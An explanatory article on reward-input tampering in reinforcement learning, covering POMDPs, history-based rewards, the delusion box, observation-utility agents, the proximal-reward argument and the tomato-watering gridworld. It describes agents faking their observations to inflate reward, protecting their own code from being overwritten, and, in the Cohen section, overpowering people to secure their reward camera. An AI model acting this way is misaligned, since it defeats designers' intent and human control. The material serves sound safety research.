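# Reward-input tampering in partially observed environments, and whether rewards based on the full history can prevent it

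## States, observations, histories and rewards

Reward-input tampering is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent gets reward by corrupting the information its reward depends on, instead of by doing its task. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A second program, the reward function, computes the reward. A chess program's reward function can read the whole board, but a self-driving car's has to rely on sensors, which the car may be able to interfere with.

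Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the failure "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. Earlier papers call it the delusion box problem. One proposed remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has done and observed, so that it depends on both a suspicious reading and the steps that led to it. Whether this helps depends on what actions and observations can reveal about a world that nobody sees directly, a question for which there is an established theory.

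### Decision processes with and without full sight

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

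"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states as well would not improve any prediction of them. An agent in an MDP also sees the current state perfectly, though it can be unsure which state its next action will lead to.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't observe the state perfectly. A POMDP adds a set Ω of possible observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes stays put when it means to move, and whose sensors sometimes report a corner where there is a corridor. The states still obey the Markov assumption, but the observations do not, which is why histories matter. The history at step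 t is the full sequence O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, …, Oₜ of what the agent has observed and done.

### Two rooms that look alike

Suppose a robot passes a sign that points left or right with equal probability, then enters one of two rooms that look exactly the same. In one room the left-hand door leads to the goal, and in the other the right-hand door does. The sign indicated the correct door, and the robot gets one try.

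A policy that uses only the latest observation receives the same input in both rooms, so it must go left with the same probability p in each. Its chance of success is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p. A policy that remembers the sign succeeds every time.

Researchers have long used a version of this problem, the T-maze, to test whether an agent can learn to remember. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) include it among the tasks for comparing learning algorithms in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They express the general problem as an inequality, in which the probability of the next observation and reward given only the latest observation and action differs from their probability given the whole history. The latest observation is therefore not a sufficient statistic.

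A policy is Markovian if it depends on the latest state or observation alone. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives the exact condition: any two histories with the same ending must lead to the same probabilities for the next action. A Markovian policy in a POMDP thus has the form π(Aₜ | Oₜ), while a history-based policy has the form

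π(Aₜ | O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ).

A policy without memory can sometimes compensate by acting at random. Cifuentes describes a world with two states that look alike, where reaching the goal takes one action in the first state and a different action in the second. Every deterministic Markovian policy repeats a single action and never reaches the goal. A policy that picks its actions at random reaches it with probability one, because it can keep trying. In the two-room example, a wrong door ends the attempt, so choosing at random does not help.

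Memory can also be more or less reliable. In a T-maze experiment in *More Than Irrational* (2025), the agent had to make a detour to find an object that showed which end of the maze was correct. With perfect memory, it looked at the object and went straight to the correct end. With a 40% chance of losing its memory, it learned to look at the object for longer, and with a 70% chance, it learned to go back and check again. With no memory, it skipped the detour and guessed, because information it could not keep was useless to it.

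However, a history contains only what the observations have revealed, which limits what memory can do. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the version with the least information, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second version shows a grid of all earlier hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would provide, and a third also shows the ships. With a good memory, an agent in the first version can perform as well as one that sees the grid, but usually not as well as one that sees the ships. The same limit applies to reward functions that read the history as well as to policies.

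### A delivery that no single observation can confirm

The same argument works for rewards. Suppose the task is to collect a parcel at the depot and then deliver it to the office, and the reward function receives only the robot's location. One robot goes to the depot and then to the office, while another goes straight to the office without the parcel. Their latest observations are both "at the office", so any reward function that depends only on the latest observation gives them the same reward. It must therefore either reward arriving without the parcel or give no reward for completing the task.

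A reward function that looks at the history has no such trouble, provided that a visit to the depot reliably means a parcel on board. It pays when "at the office" comes after "at the depot". Everitt and colleagues write a history-based reward as

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ),

leaving room for parameters that specify which reward function is in force. A Markovian reward, by contrast, depends on the current state or observation alone. Whether a task has a Markovian reward can depend on what one counts as the state: if the contents of the hold are part of the state, "parcel at the office" is a perfectly good Markovian condition on states, though still not one on observations of location.

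The reward function rarely needs to store the full history. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small automaton that keeps only the information the reward depends on. In its example, a robot brings coffee to an office. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward and moves to a second state when the robot gets the coffee. In the second state, delivering the coffee earns the reward. The reward is non-Markovian with respect to the robot's location alone but Markovian with respect to the pair (location, machine state), so ordinary learning algorithms can be applied to the pair. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) has a similar example with images, where the current image shows whether the agent is standing on an item but not which items it visited before.

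Reward machines can express only some history-based rewards. They have finitely many internal states, so they cannot, for instance, keep an unlimited count of visits to a place. They also depend on a labelling function that turns raw experience into events such as "got the coffee". The labelling function matters more for tampering, because a false event changes the machine's state just as a true one does.

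### Belief states and one update by hand

The agent, too, can replace the history with a summary. A belief state, in the sense of Kaelbling and colleagues, is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world. If the agent computes it correctly, it is a sufficient statistic: once the belief is known, nothing further in the history helps to predict what comes next. The rule for updating a belief b after action a and observation o is Bayes' rule:

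b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum is the probability that the action led to s′, before the observation is taken into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights this by how likely the observation is in s′, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

The standard worked example is the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent may also listen, which costs 1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. At the start it gives each side a probability of 0.5. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the new probability that the tiger is on the left is

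(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85.

If the agent opens the right-hand door now, its expected reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the reward of −1 for listening again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the door to about +6.7. A growl from the right would instead return the probability to 0.5. After a run of growls, the agent's belief therefore depends only on how many more came from one side than from the other. Kaelbling and colleagues find that under the best long-run policy, the agent listens until that difference reaches two. When they lower the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the required difference rises to five.

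Actions that change the world also affect the update. In another of their examples, an agent moves along a row of four cells. The third is the goal, the others look alike, and a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells. After it moves east once and does not see the goal, its beliefs for cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure it is in cell four, although it received the same observation after both moves.

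Having a belief in some form does not guarantee that an agent will use it this way. In experiments on the tiger problem in *Belief-State Engine* (2026), one language-model agent received no summary of its beliefs and another kept one in ordinary words. Both opened a door on the first turn of every episode, after a single reading with 85% accuracy, and succeeded in 32 of 40 episodes. With the payoffs above, opening a door on that evidence has a negative average payoff. An explicit probability let the agent accumulate evidence before acting. The belief can also be approximate. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) represents it with a collection of sampled states, half of them "tiger left" and half "tiger right" at the start, and arrives at the same 0.85 after one growl. The internal state of a recurrent neural network, updated at each step, can also serve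 as the belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues also define the reward for a belief as the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by their probabilities under that belief. They concede that this looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of how states change and how observations arise, so the beliefs match the true frequencies and the average is the true expected reward. This argument depends on the model being correct, which may no longer hold when the agent can tamper with its observations.

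### What the agent is paid and what the designer wanted

In a textbook POMDP, the agent observes the state only partially, but the reward still depends on the true state. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that opens the tiger's door is penalized regardless of what it heard beforehand. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the reward function also lacks access to the state, so it computes rewards from observations. For simplicity, these are the same observations the agent receives.

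The observed reward can therefore differ from the intended reward. The observed reward is what the agent receives from the implemented reward function, the program or evaluator that does the scoring. The intended reward is what the designer would give if they knew the full state. An empty-handed robot at the office may have an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. Learning algorithms raise the observed reward, and this raises the intended reward only to the extent that the two are correlated.

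Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical example of reward-input tampering. A self-driving car that earns reward for reaching its destination discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be there already, and it stops driving. The program that computes the reward is intact and would give the right answer if its input were accurate. The change is in the observation channel, the mechanism that turns the state of the world into an observation. Some change in the channel is normal, since a camera shows something else when it turns. Everitt and colleagues therefore speak of tampering only when the agent changes the relation between the observation and the task-relevant facts beyond its intended range. This definition depends on the designer's intentions, so a physical description alone would not settle whether a given act counts.

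Reward-function tampering is interference with the scoring program or with the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, installing a reward function that always returns the maximum. The GPS reading can then be accurate, because the reward no longer depends on it. As a real analogue, they cite experiments from 1954 in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode, and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep.

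Now suppose that the designer had promised the car a reward for every kilometre driven. A car that circled a roundabout all night would collect a large reward. Its readings would be true and its program untouched, so this is gaming of a badly written reward function. The literature does not always separate the terms this way, because Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the reward function is given false information. Limiting "gaming" to cases with true inputs and an intact program is more useful for sorting cases, since it helps an engineer locate the fault. Comparing the GPS reading with the street exposes the faulty receiver, and comparing the installed program with the original exposes the forged update, but neither check would find a fault in the roundabout case. The claim that history-based rewards can prevent tampering concerns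 false inputs, and a longer record would not by itself repair a rule that rewards the wrong thing.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse these failures by asking what an agent could gain from influencing each part of its situation. They define an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that raises its observed reward. To find possible instrumental goals, they draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with no cycles in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one variable may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the variable when it decides.

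For the car, part of the diagram would contain two chains:

action → position → GPS reading → reward

action → condition of the receiver → GPS reading → reward

The designer hopes that the car will earn its reward along the upper chain, but the lower chain shows that it may also gain from tampering. A variable X can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path runs from a decision through X to a reward. The agent cannot influence X if no path leads from the decision to X, and it gains nothing by influencing X if no path leads from X to a reward. For example, sealing the receiver off completely would remove the arrow from the action to the receiver, so the faulty reading would no longer be an instrumental goal.

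The presence of a path proves much less than its absence. An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, but with the actual probabilities it may not. If the bug scrambled the GPS reading and never showed the destination, the diagram would be the same, but the car would have no reason to exploit the bug. A theorem in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes this precise for an agent with a single decision. If a suitably reduced version of the graph has a directed path from X to the reward, then some assignment of probabilities, but not necessarily every one, gives the agent an incentive to intervene on X. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) accordingly calls a diagram "compatible with" an incentive, since a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot show that one is present.

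If every path from an observation to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else. In the tiger problem, for example, a growl affects the reward only through the door the agent then opens, so the agent might want a clearer growl but has no use for a fake one. If the reward also depended directly on the growl heard at the door, there would be a new arrow from the growl to the reward, and faking the growl could become worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues' formal model of input tampering has an arrow of this kind and a separate node for the observation channel, which the agent can modify.

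These conclusions all depend on the diagram having the right arrows. *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares two diagrams of the same decision problem. Both count as causal by an older, weaker standard, but only the one that reflects the environment's full causal structure shows the correct incentives. Omitting an arrow is a factual claim that one thing does not affect another. A designer who omits the arrow from the car's actions to its GPS receiver, because nobody has yet found the bug, will conclude from the diagram that the car has nothing to gain from influencing the receiver.

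## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite what they see

The GPS bug lets the car fake one reading. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider an extreme case where an agent can replace any observation with any other just before it arrives. They call this mechanism a delusion box and ask which kinds of agent would use it. Their answer matters for history-based rewards because all four agents they consider evaluate histories, but three of them use the box.

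### An environment behind a filter

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and the box, through which every observation passes on its way to the agent. Each action has two parts:

aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aₜᵉ⟩.

The part aₜᵉ acts on the inner environment, as turning a steering wheel would. The part dₜ is a program for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation oₜᵉ, the agent receives

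oₜ = dₜ(oₜᵉ).

At the start, the box runs the identity function, which lets everything through unchanged. The agent can replace this with a program that leaves the camera image alone but sets the reward to 1, or with one that ignores the inner environment and shows "at the office" forever. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign whatever probability the argument requires to the existence of a box.

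The agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every computable environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is useful for studying what an ideal learner would do. An environment is a program q that takes the agent's actions and returns observations. The agent gives each program a prior probability ρ(q) and discards those that contradict its experience. For a history h, ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that fit h.

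A utility function u assigns a number to the history at each step, and a horizon function determines the weight of each future step. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total weighted utility. The four agents differ only in these two functions.

| Agent | Utility of the history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
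| Goal-seeker | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(h) | One step, a fixed distance ahead |

The reward-seeker is an ordinary reinforcement learner whose observation consists of a reward and other information. The knowledge-seeker's utility rises as ρ(h) falls, and ρ(h) falls when new observations rule out environments that were possible before.

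### When faking becomes the better bet

Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 is that the reward-seeker will use the box. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, so the only question is how sure it must be that there is a box. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects for honest work if there is one. By using the box it expects more than

P · 1,

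because it receives 1 if the box exists and may still receive something if not. By working honestly it expects less than

P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r),

where the 1 that multiplies (1 − P) is the most that a world without a box could pay. Using the box is therefore better once P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches when P passes 0.67, and if the average is 0.9, it switches when P passes 0.91. The agent needs more evidence to switch when honest work earns more, but enough evidence will always make it switch unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

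These figures are upper bounds on the P at which the agent switches to the box, because the derivation assumes that honest work would bring the full reward in a world without a box. If the agent expects only r there too, honest work is worth r, and the box is better as soon as P exceeds r. For r = 0.5, that lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement, would also use the box, because the box is an improvement by the machine's own measure.

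Statement 2 concerns the goal-seeker, whose threshold can be far lower. Consider the delivery robot again, and suppose its goal is to observe the depot, then the corridor, then the office. This is a history-based goal, of the kind that exposed the robot without a parcel. With a delusion box, however, the robot can show itself the three observations in three steps without going anywhere. Suppose an honest delivery takes ten actions. Every step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so the fake delivery is worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, if the box exists, while the honest one is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Faking is better when

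P · 1/8 > 1/1,024,

that is, when P exceeds 1/128, or about 0.008. In general, if the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal has length n and honest work takes l actions, the goal-seeker uses the box no later than when P > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ.

Requiring a longer record removes the time saved by faking, but a fake record can still be more reliable than a real delivery. If the robot needed ten observations to satisfy the goal, faking them would take as long as the delivery, and the formula would give a threshold of 1. But the formula assumes that honest work always succeeds. If one delivery in five fails, honest work is worth only 0.8 × 2⁻¹⁰, and the box is worth more once P exceeds 0.8.

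### Predictable feeds and surprising ones

The prediction-seeker gains only from predicting its observations correctly, whatever they are. According to Statement 3, it will still use the box. The argument depends on how many mistakes a learner makes before it knows its environment. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight, so a learner in environment q makes about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes.

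Suppose that the environments with a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 1/8, while the true environment, which is one of them, has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The agent then needs about 3 mistakes to learn that it has a box, but about 20 to learn how its world works. Once it considers a box more likely than not, it can program the box to show the same thing forever and never make another mistake. Learning more about the real world would only lead it to make more mistakes.

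The same feed is worthless to the knowledge-seeker. Every environment with a delusion box would show the agent exactly what it had programmed the box to show, so the feed can't help it tell those environments apart. In the example, if the agent sees only this feed, ρ(h) can't fall below 1/8 and the utility can't rise above −1/8. Real observations can bring ρ(h) down towards one in a million and the utility up to almost zero. The knowledge-seeker therefore does best by leaving the box alone and investigating the inner environment.

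In Statement 4, Ring and Orseau make the slightly weaker claim that the *optimal* knowledge-seeker, which already knows the true environment when it plans, will not *consistently* use the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as statements with arguments rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The threshold calculations are easy to check, but extending the result from an ideal planner to a learner depends on the expectation that the learner will converge.

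Noise is also a problem for Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) calls an agent with this form of utility the Square agent and groups it with the Shannon agent, whose utility is −log ρ(h). Both seek observations that they consider improbable. Such observations are informative in Ring and Orseau's environments, which are deterministic programs, but in a noisy environment the agent may seek out random numbers, which are improbable and teach it nothing.

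*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows the result on a small grid where a tile next to the agent's starting position emits random observations. The Square and Shannon agents stop exploring and keep watching the tile. A third agent, which earns utility only when an observation changes its beliefs about the environment, ignores the tile and explores normally. The difference is smaller without the noisy tile. On a standard 10 × 10 grid with one dispenser that gives rewards at random, the Square agent visits 87% of the reachable tiles in 200 steps and the third agent visits 99%, when both use the better of two world models.

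A delusion box with access to a random number generator would presumably attract the Square agent in the same way. The belief-changing agent should resist both noise and its own fabrications, since it learns from neither. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) likewise finds that noise distracts agents of the Shannon type, while in deterministic computable worlds both types eventually act optimally. So Ring and Orseau's conclusion holds for the worlds they consider, and a change to the utility function can extend it to noisy ones. However, neither agent has a reason to do useful work for its designer, such as delivering parcels, because its utility depends only on learning about the world.

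### Which agents blind themselves

The three agents that use the box differ in how much of the real world they can still observe. The reward-seeker has to falsify only the reward part of its observation and can let the rest through. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user whose ability to reason and perceive the world is intact. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they cannot observe the real world while they use the box.

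This difference matters when the environment can harm the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They compare each agent with a "survival agent", which receives a utility of 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of zero. The optimal reward-seeker then receives full reward whenever its code is intact and none otherwise, so it behaves like the survival agent. It no longer has a reason to do the task, but it still sees its environment accurately and has a reason to watch for threats to its code.

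For a blind agent, survival and delusion conflict. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe place, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and turn on the box only once it is there. It may also decide that pursuing its goal without the box is better or, if that is dangerous, use the box straight away. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice because learning about dangers means making the prediction errors it is trying to avoid. The knowledge-seeker must also protect its code to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

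The reward-seeker might therefore be the hardest of the three for a designer to deal with. Its camera images could all be accurate and its responses to them sensible, even though its reward no longer had any connection to the task.

### Dewey's repair and what it leaves open

Like a history-based reward, all four utility functions take a history as input. The reward-seeker's utility depends only on the latest reward, so it ignores almost all of that history. The goal-seeker's utility depends on the whole sequence of observations but not on the actions, so it assigns the same value to a real delivery and to three fake observations. Making it depend on the actions too would at least let it vary with the program dₜ.

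But a reward based on the full history can still favour tampering, even when the history contains evidence of it, depending on how the reward function evaluates that evidence. The prediction-seeker bases its predictions on the full history, including the programs it has sent to the box, and those programs make its fake feed easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker has the same information, but the same feed is useless to it.

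*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), presented at the same conference as Ring and Orseau's paper, argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. If the reward arrives from outside, through a button or a wire, an agent can gain by taking control of whatever sends it. Dewey proposes an observation-utility maximiser instead. Its designer gives it a utility function U over interaction histories, which it uses to evaluate the futures it could bring about. It has no incoming reward signal to seize. Nor does it gain by replacing U with a function that gives higher scores, since it judges that plan by its current U, and the resulting future may score badly.

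This deals with tampering with the reward signal and the reward function, but not with the delusion box, because U still depends on observations. An agent whose U gives high value to images of a clean room can put a screen showing one in front of its camera, and its current U will rate the result highly. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker is in effect an observation-utility maximiser with a U that ignores actions. Dewey later proposed value learners, agents that are unsure which utility function is right and treat their experience as evidence about it. Bill Hibbard responded to the delusion box by proposing to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations.

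Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, state the gain and the gap in one comparison. An ordinary agent maximises the discounted sum of the rewards it will receive:

Σₖ γᵏ rₖ.

The alternative agent imagines each future history and evaluates it with the reward function R̃ₜ that it has at present:

Σₖ γᵏ R̃ₜ(a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ).

For the ordinary agent, any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal, even if tampering produced those rewards. The alternative agent evaluates histories with its present reward function, so changing tomorrow's reward function or the reward signal has no effect on the total it maximizes. That leaves only the observation to tamper with. Everitt and Hutter give the delusion box as an example of this, along with a surveillance agent that blacks out its cameras so that it sees no crime. Their alternative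 also requires an agent with an explicit model of the world, because it has to predict a future separately from evaluating it. They leave open how a model-free learner, which estimates the value of actions directly, could do the same.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories, including histories that end early, and proves that an optimal policy exists. This makes the idea of an agent with history-based utility precise, but it does not by itself prevent tampering, because the optimal policy for a badly chosen utility function may still be to fake the history.

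### Why honest data cannot reveal the source of reward

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has come to believe the delusion box exists. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a reason why a capable agent would look for such a box. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents their argument through a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a reinforcement learner receives the number the camera records as its reward.

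The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen distinguishes two models. On the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so both models give every past reward the same probability. By Bayes' rule,

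Pr(distal | data) / Pr(proximal | data) = Pr(distal) / Pr(proximal).

As long as the camera sees the number the box displays, more readings don't change the odds between the two models. The agent can find out which is right only by making the two numbers differ, for instance by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3. It then receives a reward of 1, which is impossible under the distal model. From then on it has reason to maximise what the camera sees.

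The argument, as Cohen sets it out, assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, and so recognise the value of testing those hypotheses. It must not start with an overwhelming preference for the distal model, and it must lose little by running the experiment. The catastrophic conclusion further requires that the agent be able to overpower people who try to stop it. The Conversation argues that such an agent would never finish securing its camera, since more energy could always make interference a little less likely. This resembles Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker that turns into a survival agent, though Cohen and colleagues derive the behaviour from the agent's uncertainty about its reward, without giving it a delusion box.

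The third assumption looks the most open to dispute, and Cohen accepts that it can fail. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer and people who read the score. A program that strongly prefers simple models might never consider the second, and even if it did, it is hard to see which chess moves would test it. An agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen also reports designing an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, but does not expect ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce one by accident.

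One of the interviewers suggested putting sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the designer needs some signal for "does not count", such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", and it fits the new data as well as the distal model does. Each addition makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and with enough of them an agent might stop giving it much weight. Cohen would like people to work out whether that approach is reasonable.

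An observation-utility maximiser does not have to infer where its reward comes from, because it computes its utility U itself. But if U depends on the camera image, the proximal model is true by design, and the agent does not need the sheet-of-paper test to learn this.

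## Two experiments in which the agent can set its own reading: tomato watering and self-grading

Ring and Orseau's delusion box was a thought experiment about ideal planners. Two later experiments tested real learning programs in similar setups. In the first, a program can walk to a cell where its view of a garden becomes false. In the second, a language model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward. In both, the reward depends only on the latest reading, which the agent can set to the maximum.

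### A garden with a bucket in it

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid. One of them, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord, is a garden of tomato plants. The agent waters a plant by walking onto its cell, and at each step every watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. One cell contains a bucket. While the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered, whatever their real condition.

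Each world also has a performance function that the agent never sees, which measures the intended reward. In the garden, it counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

The released code, DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, gives the exact rewards. There are 13 plants, eight of them watered at the start, and the agent earns 0.02 per step for each plant that looks watered. An agent that stays off the bucket can earn at most 0.26 per step. When the agent stands on the bucket, all 28 floor cells, including the empty ones, look like watered tomatoes, so it earns 0.56 per step. The code also sets the chance of drying at 5%, not 3%.

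The agent can't sustain even 0.26 for long, because plants keep drying while it is elsewhere. If it keeps walking the 18-step circuit around the two rows of plants, each plant is wet about 64% of the time. That makes 8.3 wet plants on average and a reward of about 0.17 per step, less than a third of what the bucket gives.

Leike and colleagues trained two programs in the garden: A2C, which learns a policy directly, and Rainbow, which learns to estimate the value of each action. They trained each program for a million steps, in episodes of up to 100 steps, repeated the training with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both programs learned to collect a high observed reward but scored badly on the performance function, because they altered their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

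This result was expected in 2017 and is now mainly of historical interest. Leike and colleagues point out that neither program had any way to handle a reward function that differs from the designer's intention. Both also used networks without memory, although Rainbow's input combined two successive steps.

They also discuss whether the test is fair, since it is unclear how the agent should know that the bucket only changes its view. The cell might instead switch on a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, and the latest observation would look the same. The history would differ, though, once the agent stepped off the cell and saw dry plants again, and a history-based reward could use that difference. Leike and colleagues reply that designers of real systems will also make mistakes in their reward functions, and that an agent with other sources of information about its reward can sometimes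 do the right thing anyway.

### Learning a cell's reward from somewhere else

They had decoupled reinforcement learning in mind as the remedy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues developed it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), after proving a general form of the sprinkler objection. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it.

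If any pattern of errors is possible, every world has a mirror world that produces the same observations but where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. A policy behaves identically in both because the observations are the same, so its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed total. So any policy's worst-case regret (the most its true reward can fall short of the best possible) is at least half that of the worst policy. Without some assumption about the errors, no learning method can do much better than any other.

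Everitt and Krakovna's group therefore assume that at most q states give false readings, and that the designers may know some states to be safe. An ordinary reinforcement learner can still fail under this assumption, because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If a state's reading is falsely high, no other reading contradicts it. In a test on a small grid, one tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while a goal tile had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled on the tile with the false reading. Its average observed reward was 0.923, and its average true reward was 0.009.

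Even an agent that cares only about the true reward and treats the reading as evidence can do almost as badly as possible when two or more states may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which this happens because the agent cannot find out which readings to distrust.

With decoupling, an agent in state s receives a reading for a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. Some states may give no reading for some others. The errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the reading, so it can check a suspicious reading against readings of the same state received elsewhere.

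In a simple example, two rooms are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. An ordinary learner, which can read a room's value only from inside that room, reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true values could be (0, 1) if both readings are right, (1, 1) if the first is wrong, or (0, 0) if the second is wrong, so the learner has ruled out only (1, 0). A decoupled learner can read both rooms' values from either room. If it reads (0, 1) in both, the true values must be (0, 1), because any other values would mean that both rooms gave false readings.

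The general theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent then learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can read each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q of the readings are wrong and all the others agree. If the agent then plans for true reward, its average regret tends to zero.

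The garden has only one bad cell, but a state also includes which of the 13 plants are watered, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 states in which the agent stands on the bucket. This makes q 8,192, and a majority vote needs more than 16,384 other viewpoints. The remaining 28 cells provide 229,376, which is enough if something can supply correct readings from those cells.

The readings might come from a person who carefully evaluates situations while the agent is back in a safe place, or from stories that describe how good various outcomes are. Watching a person at work is less reliable because it mainly reveals the value of states near the current one. Everitt and colleagues give an example where a learner misperceives the person's actions in one state and never gets the evidence to correct the mistake. For cases without enough outside readings, they suggest a cruder method, in which the agent picks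 at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the state with the highest. On the same small grid, this raised the average true reward to 0.378 with one goal tile and to 0.765 with four. The method works best when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

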